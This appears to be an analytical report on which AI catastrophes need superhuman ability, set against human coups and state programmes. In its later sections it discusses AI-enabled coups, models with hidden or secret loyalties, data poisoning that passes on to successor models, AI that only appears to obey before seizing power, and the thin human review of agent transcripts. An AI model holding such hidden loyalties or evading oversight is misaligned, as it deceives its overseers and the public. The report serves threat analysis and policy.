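# Which AI catastrophes need superhuman capability, and which a well-funded human conspiracy could already cause

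## The question and the human yardstick

Catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are the ways AI systems, or people who use them, could kill very large numbers of people or take lasting power over them. Writers on the subject discuss coups, corrupt governments, biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure, takeovers by AI systems and human extinction. People have done some of these things without AI, though nobody has caused human extinction. In Peru in the 1990s, for example, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos bribed judges, legislators and television owners until many of the institutions that should have restrained the government were working for it.

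People already bribe governments, and an AI system could help them do it, perhaps more cheaply. No group of people has managed to wipe out humanity, and an AI system might need abilities that no group has in order to do so. Most proposed catastrophes fall somewhere between these two, and it is often unclear whether AI would have to be smarter than people to cause them or whether a large supply of ordinary, obedient work would be enough.

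The answer matters for policy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure, but do not say where to set the first limit. If the limit is above the human level, as the wording implies, it protects against catastrophes that need more than human ability and does little about the rest. A model's perplexity score also stays the same whether one copy is running or a million. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science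 officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

The answer also affects what to spend money on. If a rich group of people could already cause a disaster, disease surveillance or software patching is worth paying for whoever the attacker is. The marginal uplift from AI (the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in the harm done) may then be small for that group but large for a poorer one.

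Analysts sometimes assume superhuman capability without testing whether the catastrophe requires it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps risks from hazard to consequence, starts its pathway for sudden loss of control with a superintelligent AI and ends it with human extinction. The paper says that discussions of this risk tend to put less work into concrete scenarios and risk models because they focus on preventing superintelligence or giving it acceptable goals. Assuming superintelligence from the start also lets analysts skip working out which stages people could not have completed.

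### Four levels of harm

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, grades harms from those that affect particular people up to threats that could permanently derail civilisation, and gives as a general rule that more capable AI creates larger risks. For a comparison with human groups the upper part of that scale needs finer divisions, because what people can do changes a good deal along it. Four levels will serve:

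- mass casualties: thousands of deaths or more from one event or campaign
- control of one state: a group holds a country and its people have no lawful way to remove it
- control of the world: one group, or one set of AI systems, holds power over everybody and nobody can take it back
- extinction: no humans remain

A plotter does not have to achieve these outcomes in order. A coup can take over a state without killing anyone, and a terrorist group can kill thousands without gaining any power. The last two outcomes are also separate, since people might live for a very long time under a ruler they could not remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats literal extinction separately from permanent disempowerment.

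Humans may be able to cause harm through a pathway at one scale but not at a larger one. Killing everyone with a disease, for example, is harder than killing thousands, because the disease would also have to kill people who are isolated, forewarned or immune.

### Two yardsticks and four classes

Whether a catastrophe needs superhuman ability depends on which humans the AI is compared with, and a lone individual is a poor choice. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) uses "superhuman" for systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". Grace also argues that human power comes mostly from what people share and accumulate. A genius in the stone age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the oceans. An AI that is more capable than the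 best individual may therefore still be less capable than an organised group.

This report uses two kinds of group as yardsticks. A well-resourced conspiracy is a secret private group with about $10 billion, 1,000 members including experts, and ten years. It has no state powers, so it cannot conscript or arrest people or make its own activities legal. A state programme is a secret effort that a government runs with its own laboratories, staff and legal powers, which makes it stronger. Both are working definitions made for this comparison, with deliberately round figures, because no published standard defines either group.

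The conspiracy has plenty of money but few people. A thousand people working for ten years provide 10,000 person-years, and the group can spend a million dollars on each person-year. By Grace's account, the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years. If it took three years, that is 300,000 person-years, thirty times what the conspiracy has. The conspiracy can buy goods and services from outsiders who do not know what they are for, but it cannot safely add many more insiders, because each of them could reveal the plot.

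Grace also warns that "human-level capability" changes as people acquire better tools, some of them AI. The yardsticks therefore exclude all AI. A separate calculation covers how much a particular AI system adds to what people can do with the tools they already have.

Measured against these groups, pathways to catastrophe fall into four classes, again as working definitions.

| Class | What keeps people from it | What AI would have to supply |
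|---|---|---|
| Within human reach | Nothing decisive: a conspiracy or a state programme has done it, or could | Nothing, though AI may make success cheaper or likelier |
| Needs obedient labour in quantity | Too many people must cooperate or keep quiet | Loyal workers of roughly human ability, in large numbers |
| Needs superhuman skill | No human group could do it, however large, loyal or rich | Abilities that no human group has |
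| Without a plotter | The comparison does not apply, because nobody intends the outcome | No plan at all: wide use of AI may be enough |

This report sorts catastrophes by their binding constraint, the requirement that stops a group in a given case. Sometimes the constraint is finding recruits or keeping the plan secret, and then more obedient workers would help. Practical skill is harder to classify. If a group lacks a skill that other people have, an AI that supplied it would be helping with something humans can already do. The last class covers what *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or the gradual concentration of power, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

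Because the first row covers what "could" happen, placing a pathway there is a judgement when nobody has tried it, and people who agree on the history may still disagree about the placement.

### Three senses of "superhuman"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a mind can surpass ours. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster; a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together; and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do.

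The senses give different results on real tasks. A person who thought ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner. AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent* suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably fail to invent general relativity, though Einstein succeeded. Adding people helps much more when the work splits into pieces one person can handle than when one person has to hold the whole problem in mind.

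An AI counts as having superhuman skill here only if it can think better than any human group could with a realistic amount of time and money. An AI as capable as Einstein would not qualify, since a group with $10 billion could search for a person of that ability. Running more copies of an AI, or running them faster, adds to the quantity of labour rather than the level of skill.

Speed complicates the comparison with human groups, because a fast enough AI can finish work in a time that no number of people could match, such as writing an operating system in a minute. This hardly matters over a ten-year project, but it could decide a contest with defenders who need hours to react. A pathway that depends on speed needs a separate note saying so.

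The bar for superhuman skill may also be lower than it sounds where abilities do not add up across people. Grace imagines a mathematics problem of difficulty 10 at a time when the best people can solve only problems of difficulty 9. Adding more people does not help, so human society as a whole cannot solve it either. The first AI to solve the problem is then only slightly better than the best human, but already better than all humans together, including any conspiracy or state.

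The boundaries are not permanent either. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so a very large number of human-level AIs might do the research that produces smarter ones. Kaplan presents limits partly as a way to keep this process from running without human oversight. Until that research succeeds, human-level AI cannot follow a pathway that needs superhuman skill.

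### Could and would

People may never have done something because it is infeasible, because few want to, or because others stopped those who tried. The lack of a precedent is therefore weaker evidence of infeasibility than it seems. The essay *How dangerous is human-level AI?* gives reasons of all three kinds for why no human has taken over the world. Most people do not want to rule everybody, and the effort or the risk of prison and death deters many who might like to. Most lack the skill or the starting resources. Those who do get ahead face rivals who seize the next opportunity first or join forces to stop them.

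How much a record of failures shows about feasibility depends on the number of attempts. Suppose *n* groups try something independently, each with the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a hundred failures, a *p* much above 3% is hard to believe, because even at 3% there would have been only about a 5% chance of no successes. After five failures, the same reasoning excludes only values above roughly 45%, and after no attempts it excludes nothing. Real attempts are neither independent nor alike, so these figures are a rough guide at best, but a long list of failures is still some evidence about feasibility.

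The explanations also apply differently to AI. If people cannot do something, AI changes matters only by supplying what they lack. If few people want to do it, even an AI with no special ability could make a difference, by giving those few the means or by having goals that people do not share. According to the essay, an AI need not find ambition exhausting, though it might well decide that the risk of shutdown was too great. If rivals stopped earlier attempts, much depends on whether they could do so again. A human-level AI would face many rivals, as everyone else does, probably including other AI systems of similar ability.

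### Corporations and governments

Grace makes the most pointed use of the human comparison, as an objection to the standard argument for existential risk from AI. That argument has three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because goal-directed systems are useful. Second, those goals will probably be very bad for people, because human goals are hard to specify and most other goals give a system reason to seek control. Third, because these systems are more capable than people, they will take control of the future, either suddenly or by accumulating power and resources.

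Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" and finds that the argument barely changes. Corporations pursue goals, but maximum revenue is not the same as human welfare, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goal. Its staff can together do things far beyond any individual's ability. The argument therefore implies that corporations should destroy the world or take it over, which hardly anybody expects. There may be good reasons why they don't. They consist of people, who can rein them in, or they may not be clever or coherent enough. But then anyone arguing that AI is an existential risk has to show that those reasons don't apply to AI. AI Impacts' 2024 list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, still includes the objection as one that needs an explanation. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no good case that it is overwhelmingly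 likely.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, accepts the likeness between companies and superintelligences for work that divides well. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft, playing Go in 2010, probably couldn't have done much better than its strongest player. Arbital places corporate strategy nearer to Go than to airliner design, and notes that companies think no faster than their employees. Employees also have their own interests. If some of them arranged the killing of a rival's chief executive, the company would get much of the benefit while they ran the legal risk. Every company also operates among other companies, governments and customers at least as capable as itself.

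The corporate record is therefore evidence about large groups of human-level minds that are imperfectly loyal and surrounded by others as capable as they are. It supports Grace's objection to any argument that goes straight from "more capable than a person" to "able to take over", and on that point the objection succeeds. The record is much less reassuring about a million copies of an AI that all work toward the same goal, because no company has ever had a staff like that, and it provides no evidence about superhuman skill in the strict sense.

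Governments may be a better comparison than corporations. If the worry concerns the most powerful AI systems, the fair comparison is with the most powerful human groups, and the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. Governments also have a far worse record. The Nazi government murdered about six million Jews. Several governments keep nuclear arsenals that could kill many millions of people, and have more than once come close to using them. Companies may look less dangerous partly because governments would never let them own such weapons.

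Grace's parody stops being absurd at the two lower levels of harm if we replace the corporation with governments. Powerful groups with bad goals have caused mass casualties, and they have taken states and kept them. No group has reached the two upper levels, world conquest and human extinction. Several rulers tried to conquer as much of the world as they could reach, but other states stopped them, which is evidence about the strength of rivals. Almost no government has wanted human extinction, which would include its own people, so the lack of a case is little evidence about whether a state could cause it.

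The reply based on governments only partly defends the standard argument. A government can do more harm than a company mainly because it has territory, weapons, legal authority and the acceptance of millions of people, not because it is cleverer. An AI system does not get those things by being intelligent. Grace argues more generally that its power would depend on what society lets it have, such as rights, money and positions of trust. Rulers depend on officials to carry out their orders and soldiers to enforce them, and any of these people can refuse. AI workers that never refused would free a ruler from that dependence, even if they were no cleverer than the people they replaced.

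## Military coups carried out by people

In a coup d'état, people inside a government or its armed forces illegally remove its leader. Coups are the best-documented way for a small group to take control of a country. According to the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, coups account for more than half of the roughly 145 irregular exits of national leaders between 1945 and 2015.

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) is one of the standard counts of coups. It includes only open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. An attempt need not involve any deaths, and most are bloodless. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet coup of August 1991 counts as a failure because its leaders deposed President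 Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

The definition leaves out popular uprisings, invasions and attacks by mercenaries. It also leaves out plots that were never openly attempted, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists, checked 1,259 alleged coups that remained in doubt and rejected nearly two-thirds of them. Their final list has 457 attempts in 94 countries. Just under half of the attempts (227) succeeded.

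| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

More than two hundred successful coups show that people of ordinary ability can seize a state. The success rate is harder to interpret, because it covers only groups that thought their chances were good enough to act. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a University of Illinois registry that uses a broader definition, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Counting the conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%, and it would fall further if quietly abandoned plots could also be counted.

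### Where coups happen, and how often

Coup attempts have become much rarer since their peak in the mid-1960s, when 12 coups succeeded in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) lists more than 490 attempts since 1950. Subtracting Powell and Thyne's 457 up to 2010 implies two or three a year since then, compared with seven or eight a year before.

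The success rate has not fallen in the same way. Twelve of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. In Africa, Powell counted 13 attempts from 2021 to 2023, of which eight succeeded, according to Index on Censorship. Perhaps only groups with a good chance of success now attempt coups.

Powell and Thyne sort their cases by region, not by income or type of government. In a 1990 article on poverty and what they called the coup trap, John Londregan and Keith Poole found that coups were much more likely in poor countries than in rich ones, and more likely still where one had already happened. Coups have removed both elected and military governments. Niger's 2023 coup removed an elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, while Burkina Faso had two successful coups in 2022, the second against the officer who had led the first. Coup attempts are rare in established democracies, and those by officers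 in France in 1961 and Spain in 1981 failed. The clearest exception is Chile, where the armed forces overthrew a long-standing democracy in 1973.

At least four more attempts took place between October 2025 and August 2026, all in Africa. Soldiers took power in Madagascar on 14 October 2025. In Guinea-Bissau, senior officers reportedly detained President Umaro Sissoco Embaló on 26 November, a day before the official election results were due. *Beyond Coup Events* (2026), a policy paper from the United Nations Development Programme, covers both cases and a failed attempt in Benin, where a group of soldiers targeted the president's residence on 7 December and briefly held the state broadcaster. The attempt collapsed after regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened, according to the magazine ADF.

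Niger's military rulers survived a coup attempt on 29 August 2026 after several hours of fighting in the capital. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added it to their data and warn that substantial revisions are coming, so all these totals may change.

### Why soldiers choose a side

The people who start a coup are usually a small part of the army. In Ghana in April 1967, a lieutenant with about 120 soldiers came close to overthrowing the government. A force of that size cannot defeat a national army, so the result depends on what the rest of the armed forces do.

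Singh, in *Seizing power* (2014), explains soldiers' behaviour during a coup with a coordination game, a situation in which each person does best by doing what most of the others do. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and ending up on the losing side, so they back whichever side they expect to win. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, people on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup has a chance, and choosing wrongly is extremely dangerous.

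A simplified calculation, which is not Singh's own, shows how strong this effect can be. Let *q* be a soldier's estimate of the chance that the coup will win, *L* the loss from having backed the losers, and *b* the value the soldier places on supporting the government for its own sake. Backing the coup carries an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*. Backing the government carries an expected loss of *qL*, less the benefit *b*. The soldier does better by joining the coup when

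*q* > 1/2 + *b*/(2*L*)

If the loss matters ten times as much as the preference, a soldier who likes the government will still join once the coup's chance of success passes 55%, and one who dislikes it just as strongly (*b* is then negative) will join once it passes 45%. The two act differently only when the chance is between 45% and 55%.

The game also has two stable outcomes, and the same army with the same opinions can produce either one. If everyone expects the government to survive, nobody joins the coup and the government survives. If everyone expects the government to fall, they all change sides and it falls.

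Singh compares this account with two others. One treats a coup as a battle, which the side with more troops and weapons wins. The other treats it as a kind of election, in which soldiers follow their grievances and political loyalties. The battle account does not easily explain why so many coups are bloodless, or how small forces take over from much larger ones. The Soviet coup, to which Singh gives a chapter, fits it particularly badly. The coup's leaders included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded nearly all the force in the country.

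Grievances explain why people attempt coups better than they explain why coups succeed. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes plenty of discontent in Niger's army before the August 2026 coup attempt. Junior officers and frontline soldiers bore the burden of a worsening war against jihadist groups and had little say in how to fight it. At one garrison in 2025, soldiers mutinied over shortages and detained the senior officers who came to negotiate. The coup attempt failed even though it included frontline soldiers from the region with some of the heaviest losses.

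Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Attempts by the highest-ranking officers succeed most often and attempts from the lowest ranks least often. Singh attributes this to the effect a senior officer's position has on what other soldiers expect. The main case is Ghana, which had about ten coups and attempts (Anderson 2016), allowing comparisons within a single army. The strategic analyst Mitchell Sutton rates both the statistics and the interviews highly.

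The evidence for Singh's theory has limits. Senior officers also command more troops, so the battle account predicts the same pattern by rank. Nobody measured soldiers' expectations during a coup, and people who ended up on the winning side have reasons to make their choice look good afterwards. The theory is probably right about the large group of soldiers who wait to see what happens, but it explains less about the committed minority who start a coup or those who would resist at any odds.

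Foreign troops do not fit the model well either. The Nigerian forces that intervened in Benin had their own chain of command and did not need to guess which side the Beninese army would take. In Niger, Russia said its Africa Corps had helped repel the coup attempt, according to allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026). Even a small force can matter a great deal if its loyalty does not depend on which side seems to be winning.

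### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. Shortly before, he had called 11 cabinet members to the president's office. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that several of them, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, later testified that Yoon had told them of his decision without inviting discussion. After the declaration, a military decree banned political activity, including parliament's, and placed the media under military control.

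Heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers got past them. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members were present, and all of them voted to demand an end to martial law. The cabinet lifted it about six hours after the announcement.

Yoon had the support of the defence minister and several senior commanders. But the plan also needed people lower down to use force against politicians, and many of them held back. Commanders testified that they had received orders to drag lawmakers out of the National Assembly building, but their troops did not carry them out. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the intelligence service, testified that he ignored an instruction to help round up politicians. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the speed of the vote to lift martial law to resistance by citizens and to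 soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively.

The troops went to parliament as ordered rather than mutinying, and some broke into the building. But parliament needed only a few hours, and the troops' slow, half-hearted obedience gave it enough time. Weeks later, presidential security staff obeyed illegal orders to stop investigators from arresting Yoon.

Powell and Thyne would not count the episode as a coup, because Yoon was already president. They excluded 52 such cases, which political scientists call self-coups. Leaders who attempt a self-coup have advantages that ordinary plotters lack, including the legal authority to give orders, and they can succeed. In 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed the congress with the army's support and stayed in power for eight more years.

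The South Korean courts have dealt with Yoon in several separate cases:

- In February 2026 a court imposed a life sentence for insurrection. Yoon appealed, and prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty. EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) gives the date of the decision.
- On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and resisting arrest. Kim describes it as the first of Yoon's cases to reach that court.
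- On 26 November the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's acquittal on a charge of lying at Han's trial about plans for the cabinet meeting, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (2026).
- On 4 December the Seoul High Court cut a 30-year sentence to 23 years in a case about drones that Yoon had sent over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) adds that the former defence minister also received 23 years and the former head of military counterintelligence ten.

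Heavy sentences should deter some future plotters, but the coordination game suggests a limit. A harsher penalty for losing raises *L*, which makes soldiers care even more about who will win. It discourages them from joining a coup that looks likely to fail, but does much less to discourage them from joining one that looks likely to succeed.

### Madagascar, October 2025

The coup in Madagascar began with protests on 25 September 2025 over power and water cuts. According to UNDP, the government responded with curfews and a show of military force, which increased the anger. President Andry Rajoelina dissolved the cabinet, then tried and failed to open a dialogue.

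On 11 October part of CAPSAT, an army unit that officially handles personnel, administration and technical services, sided with the demonstrators. Executive authority collapsed and President Rajoelina left the country. The National Assembly began impeachment proceedings, and the High Constitutional Court declared the presidency vacant. On 14 October CAPSAT announced that it was taking control of the armed forces and the state, and three days later its colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took the oath as interim president. The African Union suspended Madagascar, but the new rulers stayed in power.

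*Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*, a Deccan Chronicle article by the head of a research team on coups, notes that CAPSAT also helped bring Rajoelina to power in the 2009 coup. Soldiers who remembered that had good reason to think the unit could win again.

Rajoelina was in a weak position. Ten of the 12 opposition candidates had boycotted the 2023 election, and turnout was only 46%. Public trust in the courts scored 0.081 out of 10 on UNDP's index, the lowest in Africa. In Seoul, by contrast, crowds and parliament acted within hours against the soldiers, who could see that they would have to hurt people to go on.

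The contrast fits Singh's theory, because soldiers in each country could tell from events which side was likely to win. It fits the grievance account equally well, because the soldiers in each country also ended up on the popular side, so these two cases cannot show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, the outcome depended on the choices of people who had not planned the takeover.

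### Refusal

Soldiers and officials have stopped several other takeovers by declining to take part. In Berlin in March 1920, right-wing troops occupied the government quarter and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Most of the regular army stood aside, but senior civil servants would not carry out Kapp's orders and workers held a general strike. Kapp gave up after four days. When four retired French generals seized Algiers in 1961, President Charles de Gaulle appealed to the army by radio, and many conscripts refused to follow their officers. In Moscow in 1991, members of the KGB's special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia failed, according to Powell and Thyne, because he could not gain support throughout the military.

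The German case suggests that a new ruler needs not only soldiers but also officials to pay wages, collect taxes and keep the railways running. These officials rarely have weapons, but the ruler cannot replace them all in a week.

Soldiers do not always refuse, however. Chilean soldiers mostly obeyed in 1973, and so did Peruvian soldiers in 1992. Historians also remember refusals that stopped a coup better than those that ended with a few officers in prison, so a list of famous cases makes refusal look more effective than it is. People are more likely to refuse when they think others will too, and a parliament, a court or a large crowd can give them reason to think so. Established democracies have more of these, which helps explain why people there seldom attempt coups.

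Soldiers in rich democracies seldom attempt coups, so there is little direct evidence about how hard one would be. Part of the protection may come from a shared belief that coups do not happen there. If soldiers began to doubt this, a country could become more vulnerable to a coup without any change in its laws or its army.

### What this means for a private conspiracy

Nearly all of this history concerns insiders. The plotters in Powell and Thyne's dataset already had commands, offices or weapons, which the well-resourced conspiracy does not. Outsiders have occasionally seized power. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard took the Comoros, a small island state, with about fifty men. A similar plan against Equatorial Guinea in 2004 failed when Zimbabwean police arrested most of the mercenaries on the way. In most countries a private group would have to win over insiders, perhaps by bribery.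 A state programme is better placed because it can support insiders abroad, as the CIA did in Iran in 1953.

People can therefore take control of one state if its government is weak and its soldiers believe a coup could work. In an established democracy, the main obstacle is that a coup needs the cooperation of many people, most of whom have not joined the plot and can refuse at the last moment. Ten billion dollars and a thousand loyal members would not remove that obstacle, and neither would a cleverer plan. Coups in established democracies therefore belong to the class of catastrophes that require many obedient workers, which AI systems could supply if they replaced soldiers and officials.

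## Coups with AI in place of people

Anyone planning a coup in an established democracy needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove that need and let a small group, or even one person, take over a country like the United States. The paper's main concern is heads of state, military officials and the leaders of companies that build the strongest AI systems.

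The argument works if the AI systems do what the plotter tells them, so it does not depend on AI escaping human control. If the systems only appeared to obey, the coup might still succeed, but only until the AI took power for itself.

### Three risk factors

An AI workforce loyal to one leader would replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every ruler now needs. Forethought calls this singular loyalty, and it doesn't have to be secret. In one of its scenarios, a head of state insists during a crisis that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The armed forces are rushing to keep up with a rival, so they accept robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. In another scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Before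 either could happen, the armed forces or the civil service would have to let AI do work that people now do.

In a 2025 interview on episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Davidson said the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control over the military. But the framers did not foresee robot soldiers, and Davidson was not confident that the text rules out a robot army loyal to the president.

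Human plotters have to recruit people, and anyone they approach may report them. AI systems with hidden loyalties would replace those recruits. Such a system would seem to serve its owner while working for somebody else, and copies of it could make up an entire workforce. The AI company has to automate its own work before the armed forces become its customers. Its leaders could plant a hidden loyalty most easily once AI systems, rather than employees, were developing the next models.

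A plotter with exclusive access to the strongest AI systems would use them in place of the experts they lack, such as strategists, lawyers, weapons designers and hackers. Only the AI company, or a government agency that controls it, needs to have adopted AI for this. The plotter's chances depend on how far their systems are ahead of everybody else's, because opponents with equally good AI could use it to resist.

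AI systems loyal to a plotter would not take part in Singh's coordination game, because they would not need to guess which side will win. Davidson gives the example of a military in which 10% of the AI systems are secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The 10% would be enough for a coup, but that depends on how the other 90% behave. Systems trained to defend the lawful government would not wait to see who was winning either, so automation could also make a coup harder.

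### Does the AI have to surpass top experts?

Forethought analyzes only AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, strategy and hacking. It compares AI with experts per unit of computing, so an AI that needed far more computing than a human brain to match an expert would not qualify.

Much of the argument works without this premise. Most soldiers and clerks are not top experts, and an AI that replaced them would only have to be about as competent as they are, and more obedient. Davidson told AXRP that a head of state could carry out a coup with loyal military AI alone, and would not need a "super genius" strategist because the strategy is obvious. He was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI in the government or the army. That version relies more on what a superintelligent AI could do with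 a few factories.

Forethought describes four routes to power that use military AI, and a fifth in which AI assists a conventional coup or helps an elected leader remove the checks on their power. The last column of this table sorts the routes by what the AI would have to supply, a classification Forethought doesn't make.

| Route | Who must have adopted AI | What the AI must supply |
|---|---|---|
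| Military AI that openly obeys one leader | The armed forces | Obedient labour at a soldier's level |
| Military AI with a hidden loyalty | An AI company, then the armed forces | Obedient labour, and expert skill in AI research |
| Breaking into military AI systems | The armed forces | Probably superhuman skill |
| Secretly building a private force | An AI company with automated factories | Labour that cannot inform, and probably superhuman weapons research |
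| Conventional coup or removal of checks | The civil service, or officers who rely on AI advice | Obedient officials; better strategy would help |

State hacking programmes already break into some military computers. Taking over enough systems at once to decide a coup is much harder, and Forethought's case assumes that the attacker has far stronger AI than any defender.

Anyone secretly building a private army would need many people and a long time, so a government would notice and stop them. Obedient AI workers would solve part of this problem because none of them would reveal the plan, but they would not hide the factories. A force built in months could also defeat a national army only if its weapons were much better. Forethought expects one company's AI to put more thinking into military research in a few months than the rest of the world manages in ten years. No human group could do that,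 so this part of the argument does need superhuman capability.

Hidden loyalties fall in between. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note on defences against tampering with training data, says such attacks could become catastrophic once AI is as good as human experts at AI research. Such a system could pass its hidden loyalty on to its successors. Human researchers can do the same work, but few of them would be left at the company to notice what the system was doing.

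AI could replace a tax office well before it could replace an infantry division, because a ministry mostly needs workers who can read, write and decide, while an army needs physical work done. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, which mass production might bring below $1, but it says that matching people at all physical tasks will take significant technical progress.

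### How many workers a company could run

Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI company could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The calculation is short. It assumes that AI will by then be as efficient as the human brain for a given amount of computing, and that a company could afford to run between about a million and ten billion copies at human speed. An AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker does about 1,800, so

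human-equivalent workers = copies × 8,760 / 1,800 ≈ 4.9 × copies

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. Forethought uses figures from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. With 10^23 operations per second, one could run ten billion copies at the lower figure but only a million at the higher one, a ten-thousandfold difference.

A company could also use the same computing power to run fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do 30 working days of thinking in a day.

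Even 5 million AI workers would outnumber the well-resourced conspiracy by 5,000 to 1. But Forethought also claims that a company could put more labour into military research, hacking and planning than the whole world does now, "by orders of magnitude". About 20 million people work in research and development of all kinds worldwide. Only some of them work in these fields, but the claim would still be true only if the company had well over 5 million AI workers, or if those workers were much more skilled than people. The estimate also covers only mental work. A company with billions of AI workers would still have to build a robot for every soldier it wanted to replace.

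*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. That is 3% of the lowest figure of a million copies, but the 30,000 excludes copies that customers use.

### Which institutions have adopted AI

AI companies have gone furthest in handing work to AI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code that the company adds to its codebase. AI agents led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Senior staff still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, but the companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 AI will become able to develop its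 successors without people.

Pistillo and colleagues are mainly concerned about AI agents with bad goals. The same conditions would also help a dishonest executive, because employees who might object would see less and less of the work. Thousands of people at these companies could still notice something wrong and talk about it.

Governments are using AI more, but they are still far from replacing their staff with it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) reports that the strongest models now serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support weapons targeting. In nearly all these cases, AI helps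 a person who still has the job and can still refuse an order.

AI advisers could also help a plotter long before robots replaced any soldiers. If most officers relied on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could win them over to a coup by convincing them all at the same moment that the coup had already succeeded.

### Research on hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. The actor might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that made the model.

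Such loyalties can be narrow or broad. A narrowly loyal model does a specific thing in specific circumstances, while a broadly loyal one would look for chances in any task to help its principal, the person or group it serves, and would use its own judgement about how. A coup would probably need something close to broad loyalty, but experiments have so far produced only the narrow kind.

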